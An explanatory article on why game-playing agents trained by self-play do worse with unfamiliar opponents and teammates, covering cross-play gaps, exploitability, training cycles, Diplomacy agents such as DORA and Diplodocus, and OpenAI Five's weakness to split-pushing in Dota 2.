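# How game-playing AI trained by self-play fails against unfamiliar opponents and with unfamiliar teammates

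## Self-play training and what makes a player unfamiliar

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against, or alongside, copies of itself. The idea is more than half a century old. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) traces it from an early checkers program through TD-Gammon, which reached expert level at backgammon, to AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go after learning from expert moves and from games against itself. Later systems used self-play in video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2.

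A program trained only by playing with or against copies of itself may do much worse with or against other players. When researchers swap in a player from outside the training run, the score sometimes stays about the same and sometimes falls by more than two thirds.

### How a program learns from its own copies

A policy is the rule that maps what a player has observed to its next action. In most of these systems it is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers (weights) that takes in a description of the game and outputs a probability for each possible action. The reward is a number that the game returns during play, such as a point for a delivered dish or +1 for a win. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights by trial and error, without needing anyone to label the right moves, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy,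 2025) formally defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

In self-play, copies of the learner act as the other players. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual routine. All players start with random policies, and one learns while the rest stay frozen. At intervals, the program saves the learner's weights and loads them into every other player, and the cycle repeats. Many systems also bring back older copies. For example, OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 team trained by OpenAI, played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past selves.

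Hernandez and colleagues define self-play broadly enough to cover both variants. Their definition has a pool of policies, a rule for drawing players from the pool, and a rule for which policies enter and leave it. Every policy in the pool must derive, at least indirectly, from the one in training. An unfamiliar player is therefore an opponent or teammate, human or artificial, whose policy played no part in training.

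How an unfamiliar player can affect the score depends on the kind of game. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a common-reward game, all players receive the same reward, so they benefit from cooperating. Murphy calls all other games general-sum, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a team game like Dota 2, players cooperate with their teammates and compete against the other team.

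### The table of scores

J(a, b) is the average score of policy a when it plays with or against policy b. The two policies share this score in a cooperative game, but each has its own in a competitive game. In a hypothetical example, three laboratories each train a policy by self-play for the same two-player cooking game. The numbers below are invented and count dishes per game.

| First cook | Second cook: A | Second cook: B | Second cook: C |
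|---|---|---|---|
| A | **20** | 4 | 16 |
| B | 6 | **21** | 5 |
| C | 18 | 5 | **19** |

The laboratory that trains A observes only one cell of this table, J(A, A), and training raises that score. If A also trains with older copies of itself, the laboratory sees those scores too, but still none with B or C. Likewise, the other two laboratories see only their own cells on the diagonal. The cells off the diagonal, which pair policies from different laboratories, are not covered by any training run. Judged by the diagonal alone, B looks like the best of the three policies, but it does worst when paired with an unfamiliar player.

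Cross-play fills in the other cells by pairing agents that were trained in separate runs and have never played together. The name comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which offered the test as an easier substitute for testing with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard arithmetic. The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, here 20, and the cross-play score is the mean of the remaining cells, here 9. The difference, 11, is the self-play–cross-play gap.

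In real experiments, players often score lower with partners from other training runs than with the partners they trained with, but not always. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of players several times, changing only the random seed between runs. (The two players in a pair were separate networks that learned together, not copies of one network, but the comparison works the same way.) In a laser-tag game on a small map, pairs that had learned together scored 30.44 in total and mixed pairs 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a map where the players could observe less of the game, the loss was 71.7%. In an apple-gathering game with no tagging, it was only 0.3%, which Lanctot and colleagues suggest was because the players had no need to coordinate. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*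 (2026) also reports that driving agents from five separate self-play runs did about as well with each other as with themselves.

Chen and colleagues measure this dependence with the Level of Influence. For two players, Alice and Bob, it is the mutual information between Alice's reward and Bob's policy, given Alice's own policy. This is roughly how much we learn about Alice's reward by finding out Bob's policy. When it is zero, Bob's policy makes no difference to Alice's reward, so there is little point in training her with a variety of other players. The paper's example of low influence is a highway, where each car mostly keeps its lane and speed, and its example of high influence is a roundabout.

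In game theory, the best response to a policy b is the policy that scores highest against b, or with b as a teammate. If the table listed every possible policy, the best response would have the highest score in b's column. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. A policy that is part of an equilibrium can still do badly with an unfamiliar teammate. If A, B and C were the only policies available, each pair on the diagonal of the invented table would be a Nash equilibrium, but A and B would still make only 4 or 6 dishes together.

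Exploitability, which is defined for two-player zero-sum games, measures how much a policy loses, relative to equilibrium play, against the opponent that is worst for it. In a symmetric game, where equilibrium play scores 0 on average, the exploitability of a policy a is the largest value of J(b, a) over all possible opponents b. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The worst opponent for this player always shows paper and wins ¼ of a point per round on average, so the player's exploitability is ¼. A player who shows all three equally often has an exploitability of 0. In a large game nobody can search all opponents, so researchers train one by reinforcement learning and use its score, as Murphy notes. This score is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker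 may exist.

Competitive games need a measure like this because the cross-play average is useless in a symmetric zero-sum game. If a wins some amount from b in one cell, the mirror cell records the same amount as a loss for b, so the off-diagonal cells always average to zero. Every cell on the diagonal is also zero. Evaluators therefore have to look at individual cells, especially the worst one.

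### Why a stranger leads the game elsewhere

Take one moment in a two-player game. The situation is s, the learner takes action x, and the other player, whose policy is b, takes action y with probability b(y | s). The rules of the game, T, fix the chance of each next situation s′. Seen from the learner's side, in a two-player version of Murphy's formula, that chance is

P(s′ | s, x) = Σ_y b(y | s) · T(s′ | s, x, y)

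The other player's policy sits inside the sum. Replace b, and the same action in the same situation can lead somewhere else.

In self-play, the other player is a copy of the learner, so reinforcement learning mostly corrects the network's choices in situations that arise between copies. In situations that never arose, no reward shaped its choice, and the action it outputs is a by-product of weights tuned for other situations. Situations that training produced rarely or never are called out of distribution. A stranger who turns left where a copy would turn right can take the game into one of them. The learner then replies badly, which makes the next situation even more unusual. An exact equilibrium would not necessarily help, because, as Murphy points out, it does not specify what to do after events that equilibrium play never produces.

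*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates this effect in a toy game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she chooses, whether the number is odd or even shows which animal she saw. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can always work out the answer from the number, so the two don't need to agree on anything beforehand. Yet Alices and Bobs from ten separate self-play runs failed when paired across runs, because each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

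They then tried the same idea on Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for soups. Ten agents trained by ordinary self-play. Ten others also trained only with themselves, for the same number of steps, but started each episode from a situation the researchers had collected by pairing the different agents. These agents therefore practised continuing from situations a stranger might have left them in, without ever training with one. In the kitchen called Forced Coordination, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores shrank from 61 points to 8, and in Counter Circuit from 104 to 44. In Coordination Ring it shrank from 118 to 71, but the self-play score also rose, from 214 to 269, so some of the cross-play gain came from better play in general. Two other kitchens had almost no gap to begin with.

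This is a very direct test of the mechanism, and the results mostly support it, though a good part of the gap remains in two kitchens. Missing experience is one source of trouble with strangers. Gessler and colleagues name two others, training runs that ended in poor play and policies whose conventions (arbitrary but shared ways of acting) are incompatible. The kitchens without a gap also matter, because a player can be unfamiliar without creating out-of-distribution situations. "Unfamiliar" describes only the player's history, and a stranger may happen to play much as a copy would.

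### New opponent, new teammate, new conditions

The score J(a, b; m) depends on the two players' policies, a and b, and on the game conditions m, which are the map, the starting positions and the rules. Plain self-play raises J(a, a; m) for one fixed m. People say that an agent "fails to generalise" whether it fails when b changes or when m changes, but these are different failures.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents with every combination of familiar and new partners and conditions. In their task, two agents on a grid must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Every training method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal locations. Agents trained by ordinary self-play failed when the goals moved, and so did agents trained with varied partners on the original grid. Agents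 trained by self-play across many goal locations coped with new locations but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the locations were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and locations together.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha et al., 2025) found that varying only the layout during training also helped with new partners, and suggested that this might be a much better use of effort than varying the partners. This is plausible because new layouts, like new players, lead to situations that would not come up in a fixed self-play run. How far one kind of variety can substitute for the other seems to depend on the task.

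New opponents and new teammates also pose different problems. In a zero-sum game, an opponent gains from any situation the policy handles badly, so it has a reason to create that situation again. A teammate loses along with the policy and has reason to avoid such situations, but the pair can still fail when neither player has a weakness, as A and B do in the invented kitchen. How a policy does against new opponents is therefore weak evidence of how it will do with new teammates, and vice versa. When OpenAI Five played a human team, its opponents were new, but each of its players still had four familiar teammates. Replacing one of those players with a human adds the separate problem of working with an unfamiliar teammate.

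### Unfamiliar is not the same as stronger

When a self-play policy loses to a new opponent, the opponent may have been unfamiliar, strong, or both, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which. A club chess player who loses to the world champion, for example, has not failed to generalise, because the champion is better and would still be better after a hundred games between them.

To separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of strength, an evaluator can compare a's results against two equally strong opponents, one familiar and one not. The evaluator rates the stranger b against a panel of third players, then finds a familiar opponent f, perhaps a saved copy from a's own training, with about the same record against that panel, and compares J(a, b) with J(a, f). If a roughly matches f but loses badly to b, strength does not explain the difference. The evidence is clearest when b beats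 a but loses to players that a beats easily.

A second comparison is to retrain a with the same network and amount of play, but with players of b's kind in the pool, and then test it on others of that kind that were left out of the pool. A large improvement means that the original policy lacked experience, not capacity. Testing on b itself would be weaker evidence, because almost any policy improves against a fixed opponent once it can practise against it.

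In cooperative games, a low score with a stranger may only mean that the stranger plays badly. Wolski and colleagues guard against this by discarding training set-ups with poor self-play scores before they run any cross-play, which removed 11 of their 22 set-ups. Weak strangers probably don't explain the laser-tag result of Lanctot and colleagues either, because their strangers came from the same training procedure and differed only by random seed. The fairest benchmark for J(a, b) is the score that b achieves with its own best response. No partner could score higher with b, so only the shortfall from that score can count against a.

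## What winning against oneself proves about other opponents

There is an argument that enough self-play should produce a policy that is safe against any opponent, even an unfamiliar one. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average, whoever the opponent is, and self-play approaches an equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason self-play has done so well in chess, Go, poker and Dota 2.

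The reasoning is valid, but real training runs meet its conditions only in part, and many games don't meet them at all.

### The guarantee

Suppose policies a and b form an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and v is a's average score when they play each other. Since b is a best response to a, no opponent does better against a than b does. The game is zero-sum, so no opponent can push a's average score below v. In a symmetric game v is 0, so a at least breaks even on average against any opponent.

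The same reasoning covers policies from separate training runs. If one run finds the equilibrium (a₁, b₁) and another finds (a₂, b₂), then J(a₁, b₂) is at least v because of a₁'s guarantee and at most v because of b₂'s, so it equals v. Neither policy does worse than it would against the opponent it trained with. Cooperative games don't guarantee this, as the example of the cooks in the invented kitchen showed.

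The guarantee is also modest. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock, paper or scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Even against someone who always plays rock, this player averages 0 points per round, while always playing paper would score 1.

### Running in circles

Whether self-play reaches an equilibrium depends on how the learner uses its past versions. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner always switches to the best response to its latest version. If version 1 always shows rock, version 2 always shows paper, version 3 scissors and version 4 rock again. Each version beats the one it replaced in every round, so comparing only neighbouring versions suggests steady progress. But an unfamiliar opponent who always shows paper beats version 4 every time, just as it would have beaten version 1. Version 4's exploitability is 1, the highest possible,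 and further training of this kind will never lower it.

Over a long run, this learner shows each hand a third of the time, so a player who picked one of its versions at random before each round would be playing the equilibrium, although no single version does. In fictitious play, a learner responds to the average of all its past versions. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, that average approaches equilibrium.

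Newer learning rules often have the same condition. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have scored better in earlier rounds. They note that in two-player zero-sum games, its average policy over all rounds approaches equilibrium. This guarantee doesn't apply if a laboratory deploys only the last version.

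Hernandez and colleagues looked for cycles in a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors whose players could remember the last three rounds. They saved 100 versions of the learner over 12,800 matches and played every version against every other. Under plain self-play, a version typically beat the one just before it and lost to the one just after, and its results against more distant versions alternated between wins and losses. A learner that trained against the later half of its history beat the versions in that half and lost to those just outside it. Training against the whole history came close to the ideal, in which each version beats all earlier ones.

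Drawing opponents evenly from a growing pool of past versions favours the early ones, because they have been available longest. Hernandez and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving recent versions more weight, and the cycles returned. They report win rates from a single run per method, which they describe as representative. All the opponents were past versions of the learner, so the experiment is evidence about forgetting, not about how these policies would do against unfamiliar opponents.

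### How OpenAI Five chose its past opponents

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the danger of "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its immediate past version. This is why OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself.

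The program kept a quality score qᵢ for each past version i in a pool of N. When it needed an old opponent, it chose version i with probability

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ)

Every ten training iterations, the current version joined the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If a past version won its game, its score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the program lowered the past version's score:

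qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N · pᵢ), with η = 0.01

The agent therefore rarely played versions it beat easily and kept playing those it still struggled against. Dividing by N · pᵢ corrects for how often each version is selected. In a pool of 100, a version with a 1% chance of selection loses 0.01 points per defeat, and one with a 0.1% chance loses 0.1 points. The second version plays a tenth as often but loses ten times as many points per defeat. Over many games, how fast a version's score falls therefore depends on the agent's win rate against it, not on how often they play.

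Training against its own past versions protects the agent from forgetting what it once knew. It doesn't prepare the agent for strategies that no version ever tried. League training tries to fill that gap by adding agents whose task is to find weaknesses. It is also hard to say how much the old opponents contributed to OpenAI Five's results, such as its 99.4% win rate against the public. Berner and colleagues write that they settled many details of the system, including some large ones, without fully testing the alternatives.

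### Superhuman but exploitable

A policy can beat the best human players and still be far from equilibrium. A clear example comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. The game normally has seven players, but Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, using self-play and no human games. They invited several top players of this version, let them practise against DORA as much as they liked, and then held 26 official games. DORA's average score was 78%, after a statistical correction to reduce the effect of luck.

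The researchers then froze DORA and trained other agents solely to beat it. The best of these started from DORA's networks and won 90.5% of its games. An equilibrium policy that played both sides equally often would have held that agent to 50%.

Bakhtin and colleagues did not find this surprising. They point out that in Go, some superhuman programs beat others nearly every time, and that when players choose simultaneously, exploiting a fixed opponent is much easier than balancing one's own choices so that nobody can exploit them. Still, the top players lost even with unlimited practice games, while a program trained to exploit the same opponent won easily. Beating people, even those who have had a chance to prepare, is therefore poor evidence that a program is hard to exploit.

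One reason for the gap is that training covers only a small part of a large game. The learning method behind DORA is proven to converge in two-player zero-sum games, but only in an idealised form that stores a separate value for every situation and visits each one infinitely often. In Diplomacy, a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a single turn. The DORA paper shows a position in which France would be strong if Austria did not have exactly two actions that dislodge a key French unit. The chance of picking one of them at random is about one in a million. If Austria never tries either action in training, France never loses the unit that way, so training does not correct France's policy.

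The same thing can happen in a much smaller game. Suppose two copies always play a quiet opening worth 0 to both. Either could attack instead, which gains a point if the other defends badly and loses a point if the other defends well. As long as neither attacks, the training scores are the same whether the defence is good or bad. An exact equilibrium would exclude the bad defence, because the other player could gain by attacking, but a training run can only correct weaknesses that some copy has exploited. Even an exact equilibrium may contain other mistakes, such as failing to take advantage of an opponent's blunder, because these don't bring the score below v.

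DORA's designers added a search for overlooked actions. The search takes an action that the program already rates highly, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units, and keeps the variant that scores best against the current equilibrium. In a test on the two-player game, this raised the agent's rating from 927 to 1,023 Elo points, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Trying random actions instead added only 29 points. When DORA also ran the search during its games, the best exploiter's win rate fell from 90.5% to 85.8%, so overlooked actions were part of the problem, but most of the weakness remained.

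### Learning from a perfect opponent

Training against a perfect player may not make a policy hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect player shows all three hands equally often. Against that player, always showing rock scores 0 on average, and no other policy can do better, yet always showing rock loses every round to an opponent who always shows paper. A policy can therefore be a best response to an equilibrium player and still be as exploitable as possible.

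*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) studied this in a game with a known perfect strategy. An attacker has pieces on levels numbered 0 to K and wins if any piece reaches level K. Each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two groups. The defender destroys one group, and the pieces in the other move up a level. The defender wins by destroying every piece.

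If the defender tossed a coin to choose which group to destroy, a piece on level l would reach the top level, K, with probability 2^−(K−l). The sum of these probabilities over all pieces is the potential of the position. When it is below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the group with the higher potential each turn. The surviving group has at most half of the total, and moving up a level doubles its potential, so the total stays below 1. A piece on the top level would have a potential of 1 by itself, so no piece ever gets there.

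For example, six pieces on level 0 with K = 3 have a potential of 6/8. If the attacker divides them evenly, the defender destroys three and the other three move up. The attacker then offers two against one, and the defender destroys the two. Finally the attacker can only offer the last piece against an empty group, and the defender destroys the piece.

Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against a perfect attacker, which divides the pieces as evenly as possible. They started the games from positions with a potential of 0.95, where a perfect defender always wins. They then tested the defenders against an attacker that divides the pieces unevenly, with 10% to 40% of the potential in the weaker group. This opponent is easier in theory, but the defenders did clearly worse against it. In a separate check, trained networks sometimes destroyed an empty group and let the only piece advance.

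Defenders trained alongside a learning attacker did noticeably better against the uneven attacker, on average over eight random seeds, even though they had never met a scripted attacker of that kind. A likely reason is that a learning attacker makes mistakes, so the defender sees many divisions that a perfect attacker would never offer. This counts in favour of self-play and similar methods, because imperfect opponents can add variety.

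Raghu and colleagues also tried self-play in the strict sense, with one network playing both roles. It clearly outperformed training against a scripted attacker. But in this set-up the network only had to judge which of two groups had the higher potential, and the program derived both players' moves from that judgement. Some of the improvement may have come from this simpler task.

### Why a team is not quite one player

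Dota 2 is played between two teams of five heroes. Bakhtin and colleagues count it as equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game because teammates share all their information. This is nearly true of OpenAI Five. According to Berner and colleagues, five copies of one network controlled the team's five heroes and received almost identical observations, but each copy had its own memory and chose its own action.

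The equilibrium guarantee can be weaker when teammates choose separately. Suppose two guards defend two gates, and they stop an attack only if both are at the gate the attacker picks. One player who controls both guards can toss a coin and send them to the same gate, which stops half of all attacks. If each guard tosses a separate coin, they are both at the right gate only a quarter of the time, and no other way of choosing separately guarantees more. The guards need a shared signal to do as well as a single player.

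This loss is probably small in Dota 2, because OpenAI Five's heroes could observe one another and chose actions 7.5 times per second, so they could usually coordinate after the first moment. A second difference is harder to dismiss, because training may reach a point where no hero can improve the team's result by changing its own behaviour, even though all five could improve it by changing together. The guarantee needs an equilibrium between the two teams, and this is only an equilibrium among ten separate controllers.

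### More than two sides

In games with three or more players, an exact equilibrium may offer no protection against unfamiliar opponents. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a condition under which it does. The paper measures the vulnerability of a player's policy, which is its score with the players it trained with minus its score with the worst possible set of new players.

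Their condition starts from polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each of the others, uses the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the scores. If the scores of all players also add up to a constant, the game is a constant-sum polymatrix game. Not every equilibrium of such a game is safe, even though the game resembles a collection of two-player zero-sum games.

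MacQueen and Wright use a small three-player game to show that a policy can be part of an equilibrium and still be unsafe against other opponents. Anna can relax or defend herself, while Ben and Carl can each attack either Anna or the other. (The names are added here for readability.) A successful attack takes one point from the victim and gives it to the attacker. If Ben and Carl attack each other, their attacks cancel out and Anna can relax. Everyone scores 0, and nobody gains by changing alone. If only Ben switched to attacking Anna, he would take a point from her but lose one to Carl. But if Ben and Carl both attack her while she relaxes, each gains a point and she loses two. Relaxing was safe for Anna only because Ben and Carl were attacking each other.

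The missing condition is subgame stability. An equilibrium is γ-subgame stable if, within each two-player game, neither player could gain more than γ by changing strategy. In Anna's game γ is 1, because Ben would gain a point from her if that were the only game he was playing. Most real games don't split exactly into pairs, so MacQueen and Wright also use a number δ, the largest difference between any player's score in the real game and in a nearby constant-sum polymatrix game. If the equilibria of that nearby game, including approximate ones, are γ-subgame stable, then for n players

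vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

In Anna's game this gives 2 · 1 + 0 = 2, which is exactly what she loses. The theorem covers learning rules whose average regret shrinks to zero, where regret is how much more the player would have scored with the best single strategy in hindsight. Deep reinforcement learning doesn't always have this property.

To test the idea, they trained strategies for three-player Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two betting rounds, from many random starting points. Around these strategies, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gave a bound of about 0.026. On average, the bound was 2.5 times the actual vulnerability to strategies from other runs. δ and γ were both much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game where strategies from separate runs often work poorly together.

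The poker result covers only opponents trained by the same algorithm, and a program could lose more against other opponents. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that something similar explains why self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer Texas hold 'em, a game too large for them to check directly.

### Diplomacy with seven players

In full Diplomacy, players depend on one another in ways that can't be separated into pairs. They compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever holds 18 wins. To make progress, they usually have to help one another for a while, for example by ordering a unit to support someone else's attack, which works only if the order matches the attack exactly. In the no-press version, players can't exchange messages and must guess each other's intentions from the moves on the board. Several ways of cooperating may work equally well, as long as everyone expects the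 same one.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA for this game too, again without human data. They tested it by placing one agent among six copies of another. In a drawn game, a player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squared centre counts, so seven equal players average 1/7, or 14.3%. One comparison agent, SearchBot, was among the strongest earlier programs built from human games. Another started from human games and then improved by self-play, but kept using its original human-based network to suggest moves during training.

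| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-started agent | 0.5% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

The two DORA runs are the most informative pair because they used the same method and differed only in their random seed, so a difference in strength is unlikely to explain why each scored poorly against the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, policies close to equilibrium would have come out about even. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs may settle into different equilibria, each of which works well only among players who share it. The human-started agent and DORA did just as badly when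 they played each other.

DORA still had some success against unfamiliar opponents. It scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker agent that imitates human play. Its 11.0% among SearchBots is slightly below an equal share. But it lost most of the advantage it had among its own copies.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

If a game has many equilibria, a program that will play with people needs to find one that people use. Starting from human games is not enough, because self-play can drift away from them. Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues proposed a method called piKL in 2022, which adds a penalty for departing from human play. As Bakhtin and colleagues describe it, a player with policy π maximises

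expected score − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here τ is the anchor policy, a network trained to imitate human games. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours actions that τ makes unlikely. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. After many rounds of search, the probability of choosing an action x is approximately proportional to

τ(x) · e^(Q(x)/λ)

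where Q(x) is the action's average score so far.

Suppose people choose action X 90% of the time and action Y 10% of the time, and X scores 0.20 while Y scores 0.30. With λ = 1, the program chooses Y about 11% of the time, almost as people do. With λ = 0.1, it chooses Y 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01, almost always. The program therefore adopts an action that people rarely choose only if that action scores clearly higher. When several ways of cooperating score about the same, the program chooses the one people usually choose.

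Bakhtin and colleagues extended the method so that λ varies between players. Their program models the other players as ranging from close imitators of human habits to players who mainly pursue their score, and it chooses its own moves with a low λ. They replaced regret matching with this method in DORA's self-play procedure and named the resulting agent Diplodocus. The penalty also helps with cycles. They prove that in two-player zero-sum games the latest policy converges, not just the average policy, although it converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

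The researchers first tested two variants of Diplodocus in seven-player games with agents drawn at random from a mixed population. The variants scored 29% and 28%, and DORA scored 13%. An agent that started from human imitation and then trained freely scored 15%, and a retrained version of the human-started agent in the table scored 20%. Staying close to human play seems to matter more than starting from it. The researchers also compared the agents' preferred moves with those in about 630 human games left out of training. DORA and the freely trained agent moved further from human choices as training went on, while the Diplodocus variant in this comparison stayed close to them as its score improved.

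In the main test, 62 people played 200 games, each with six humans and one agent. The humans knew that one player was an agent, but not which one. Four agents played 50 games each, including BRBot, which had trained to get the best score against six imitators of human play.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
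| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA's score is within the margin of error of an equal share, so it was roughly average among players who ranged from beginners to experts. It did far worse than in the two-player version, where its results were superhuman, and the three agents trained with human data all did much better than it did. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a Diplodocus variant as the strongest agent and as one they would most like to cooperate with.

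The tournament is weaker evidence for the finer comparisons. The error margins for Diplodocus and BRBot overlap, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 or so earlier than the rules specified. But the gap between DORA and Diplodocus is large, and it also appears in the games among agents.

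## Split play: opponents who avoid the fight and attack elsewhere

Dota 2 has only two sides, so OpenAI Five did not face the problems DORA had in seven-player Diplomacy. It did much better against unfamiliar opponents, beating the reigning world champions in April 2019 and then winning about 99% of its games against the public. But one human team beat it ten times in a row, reportedly by avoiding fights and attacking where its heroes were absent.

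### How a game of Dota 2 works

Two teams of five players start from bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each base contains a large building called the Ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's Ancient. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

Three lanes connect the bases. Small computer-controlled fighters called creeps march down each lane in a steady stream and attack any enemy units or buildings they meet. Towers guard the lanes, and a team has to destroy the towers in at least one lane before it can attack the Ancient. Heroes earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes and by destroying buildings, and they spend it on items that make them stronger. A team permanently loses any tower that is destroyed, whereas dead heroes return after a delay.

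A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so heroes who leave one lane may turn up anywhere. Most buildings have backdoor protection, which makes them much harder to destroy unless the attackers' creeps are nearby. A defender can therefore stall an attack on a tower by killing the creeps on their way there, a tactic known as creep cutting.

Split play means avoiding the main fight and attacking in several places, so that the other side must divide its forces. In Dota 2, it usually takes the form of split-pushing, which means destroying buildings in one lane while the enemy team is in another.

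### Five copies of one network

OpenAI Five (Five for short) controls each of its five heroes with a separate copy of the same network, which has about 159 million weights. At every step, each copy receives about 16,000 numbers describing the visible game, such as the position and health of units, and chooses a basic action and a target. An extra input identifies the copy's hero, so the five heroes can do different things, such as going to different lanes.

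Berner and colleagues list four jobs that they left to hand-written rules rather than the network: choosing which abilities to improve, buying items, deciding which items to keep ready for use, and directing the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

Winning is a rare event in a game with about 20,000 decisions per hero, so the program also rewarded smaller successes along the way. A win was worth 5 points to every hero on the team and an outermost tower 2.25, while a hero who died lost 1 point. Because the program subtracted the enemy team's average reward, losing an outermost tower cost each hero 2.25 points. (The program scaled down all rewards except the one for winning as the game went on.)

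A setting called team spirit determined how far heroes shared their rewards. If hero i earns ρᵢ by itself and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the others earn nothing, so the average is 1. With τ = 0.3, the successful hero receives 3.8 points and each teammate 0.3. With τ = 1, all five receive 1 point. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, because a low value made it easier for each hero to learn the basics of fighting.

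These rewards rule out the simple explanation that Five struggled with split play because it lacked an incentive to defend its buildings. Five was penalised for losing buildings, and by the end of training a hero who went off alone to defend a tower shared fully in whatever the team earned.

### Why refusing to fight can work

The following numbers are invented. Team G keeps its five heroes together and fights very well. When nobody defends, five heroes with creeps beside them destroy two towers in four minutes, two heroes destroy one, and a lone hero destroys half of one. Five heroes aren't five times as fast as one because they have to wait for the creeps.

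If team S brings all its heroes to the fight, G wins nine times out of ten. The winner then takes two towers while the losers are dead or recovering, so on average G takes 1.8 towers and S takes 0.2.

Now suppose S refuses to fight. Two of its heroes attack the top lane and two attack the bottom lane. The fifth stays near G's group in the middle and kills G's creeps, which halves the group's speed. In four minutes, G takes one tower and S takes two. If G's group walks to the top lane instead, the two attackers there leave before it arrives, and the pair in the bottom lane still destroys a tower.

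| Team G | Team S | Towers taken by G | Towers taken by S | G's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays together | Joins the fight | 1.8 | 0.2 | +1.6 |
| Stays together | Attacks two other lanes | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Chases one pair with all five | Attacks two other lanes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sends a pair to each lane under attack | Attacks two other lanes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

G could avoid losing ground by dividing its heroes, but it may never learn this from playing against itself. When both sides group, the fights are even and each side takes one tower on average. If one hero leaves the group to attack another lane, the remaining four win only one fight in five. That hero's side then takes 0.4 towers from fights and 0.5 from the other lane, while the opponent takes 1.6, so that hero's side ends up 0.7 towers behind. If all five heroes had switched to split play together, their side would have led by one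 tower.

This is the trap described earlier, in which no hero can improve the team's result alone, although all five could together. During training, each copy varies its own hero's actions, and most heroes who go off alone do worse. The copies therefore go back to grouping, and because neither side splits up, neither practices defending against a split.

### Five heroes in one lane

Similarly, Berner and colleagues noticed at one stage of the project that OpenAI's agents tended to gather all five heroes in a single lane and fight anyone who approached. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the gold and experience available in the other lanes. The researchers regarded it as a local optimum, a strategy that beats all small variations on it but not every alternative.

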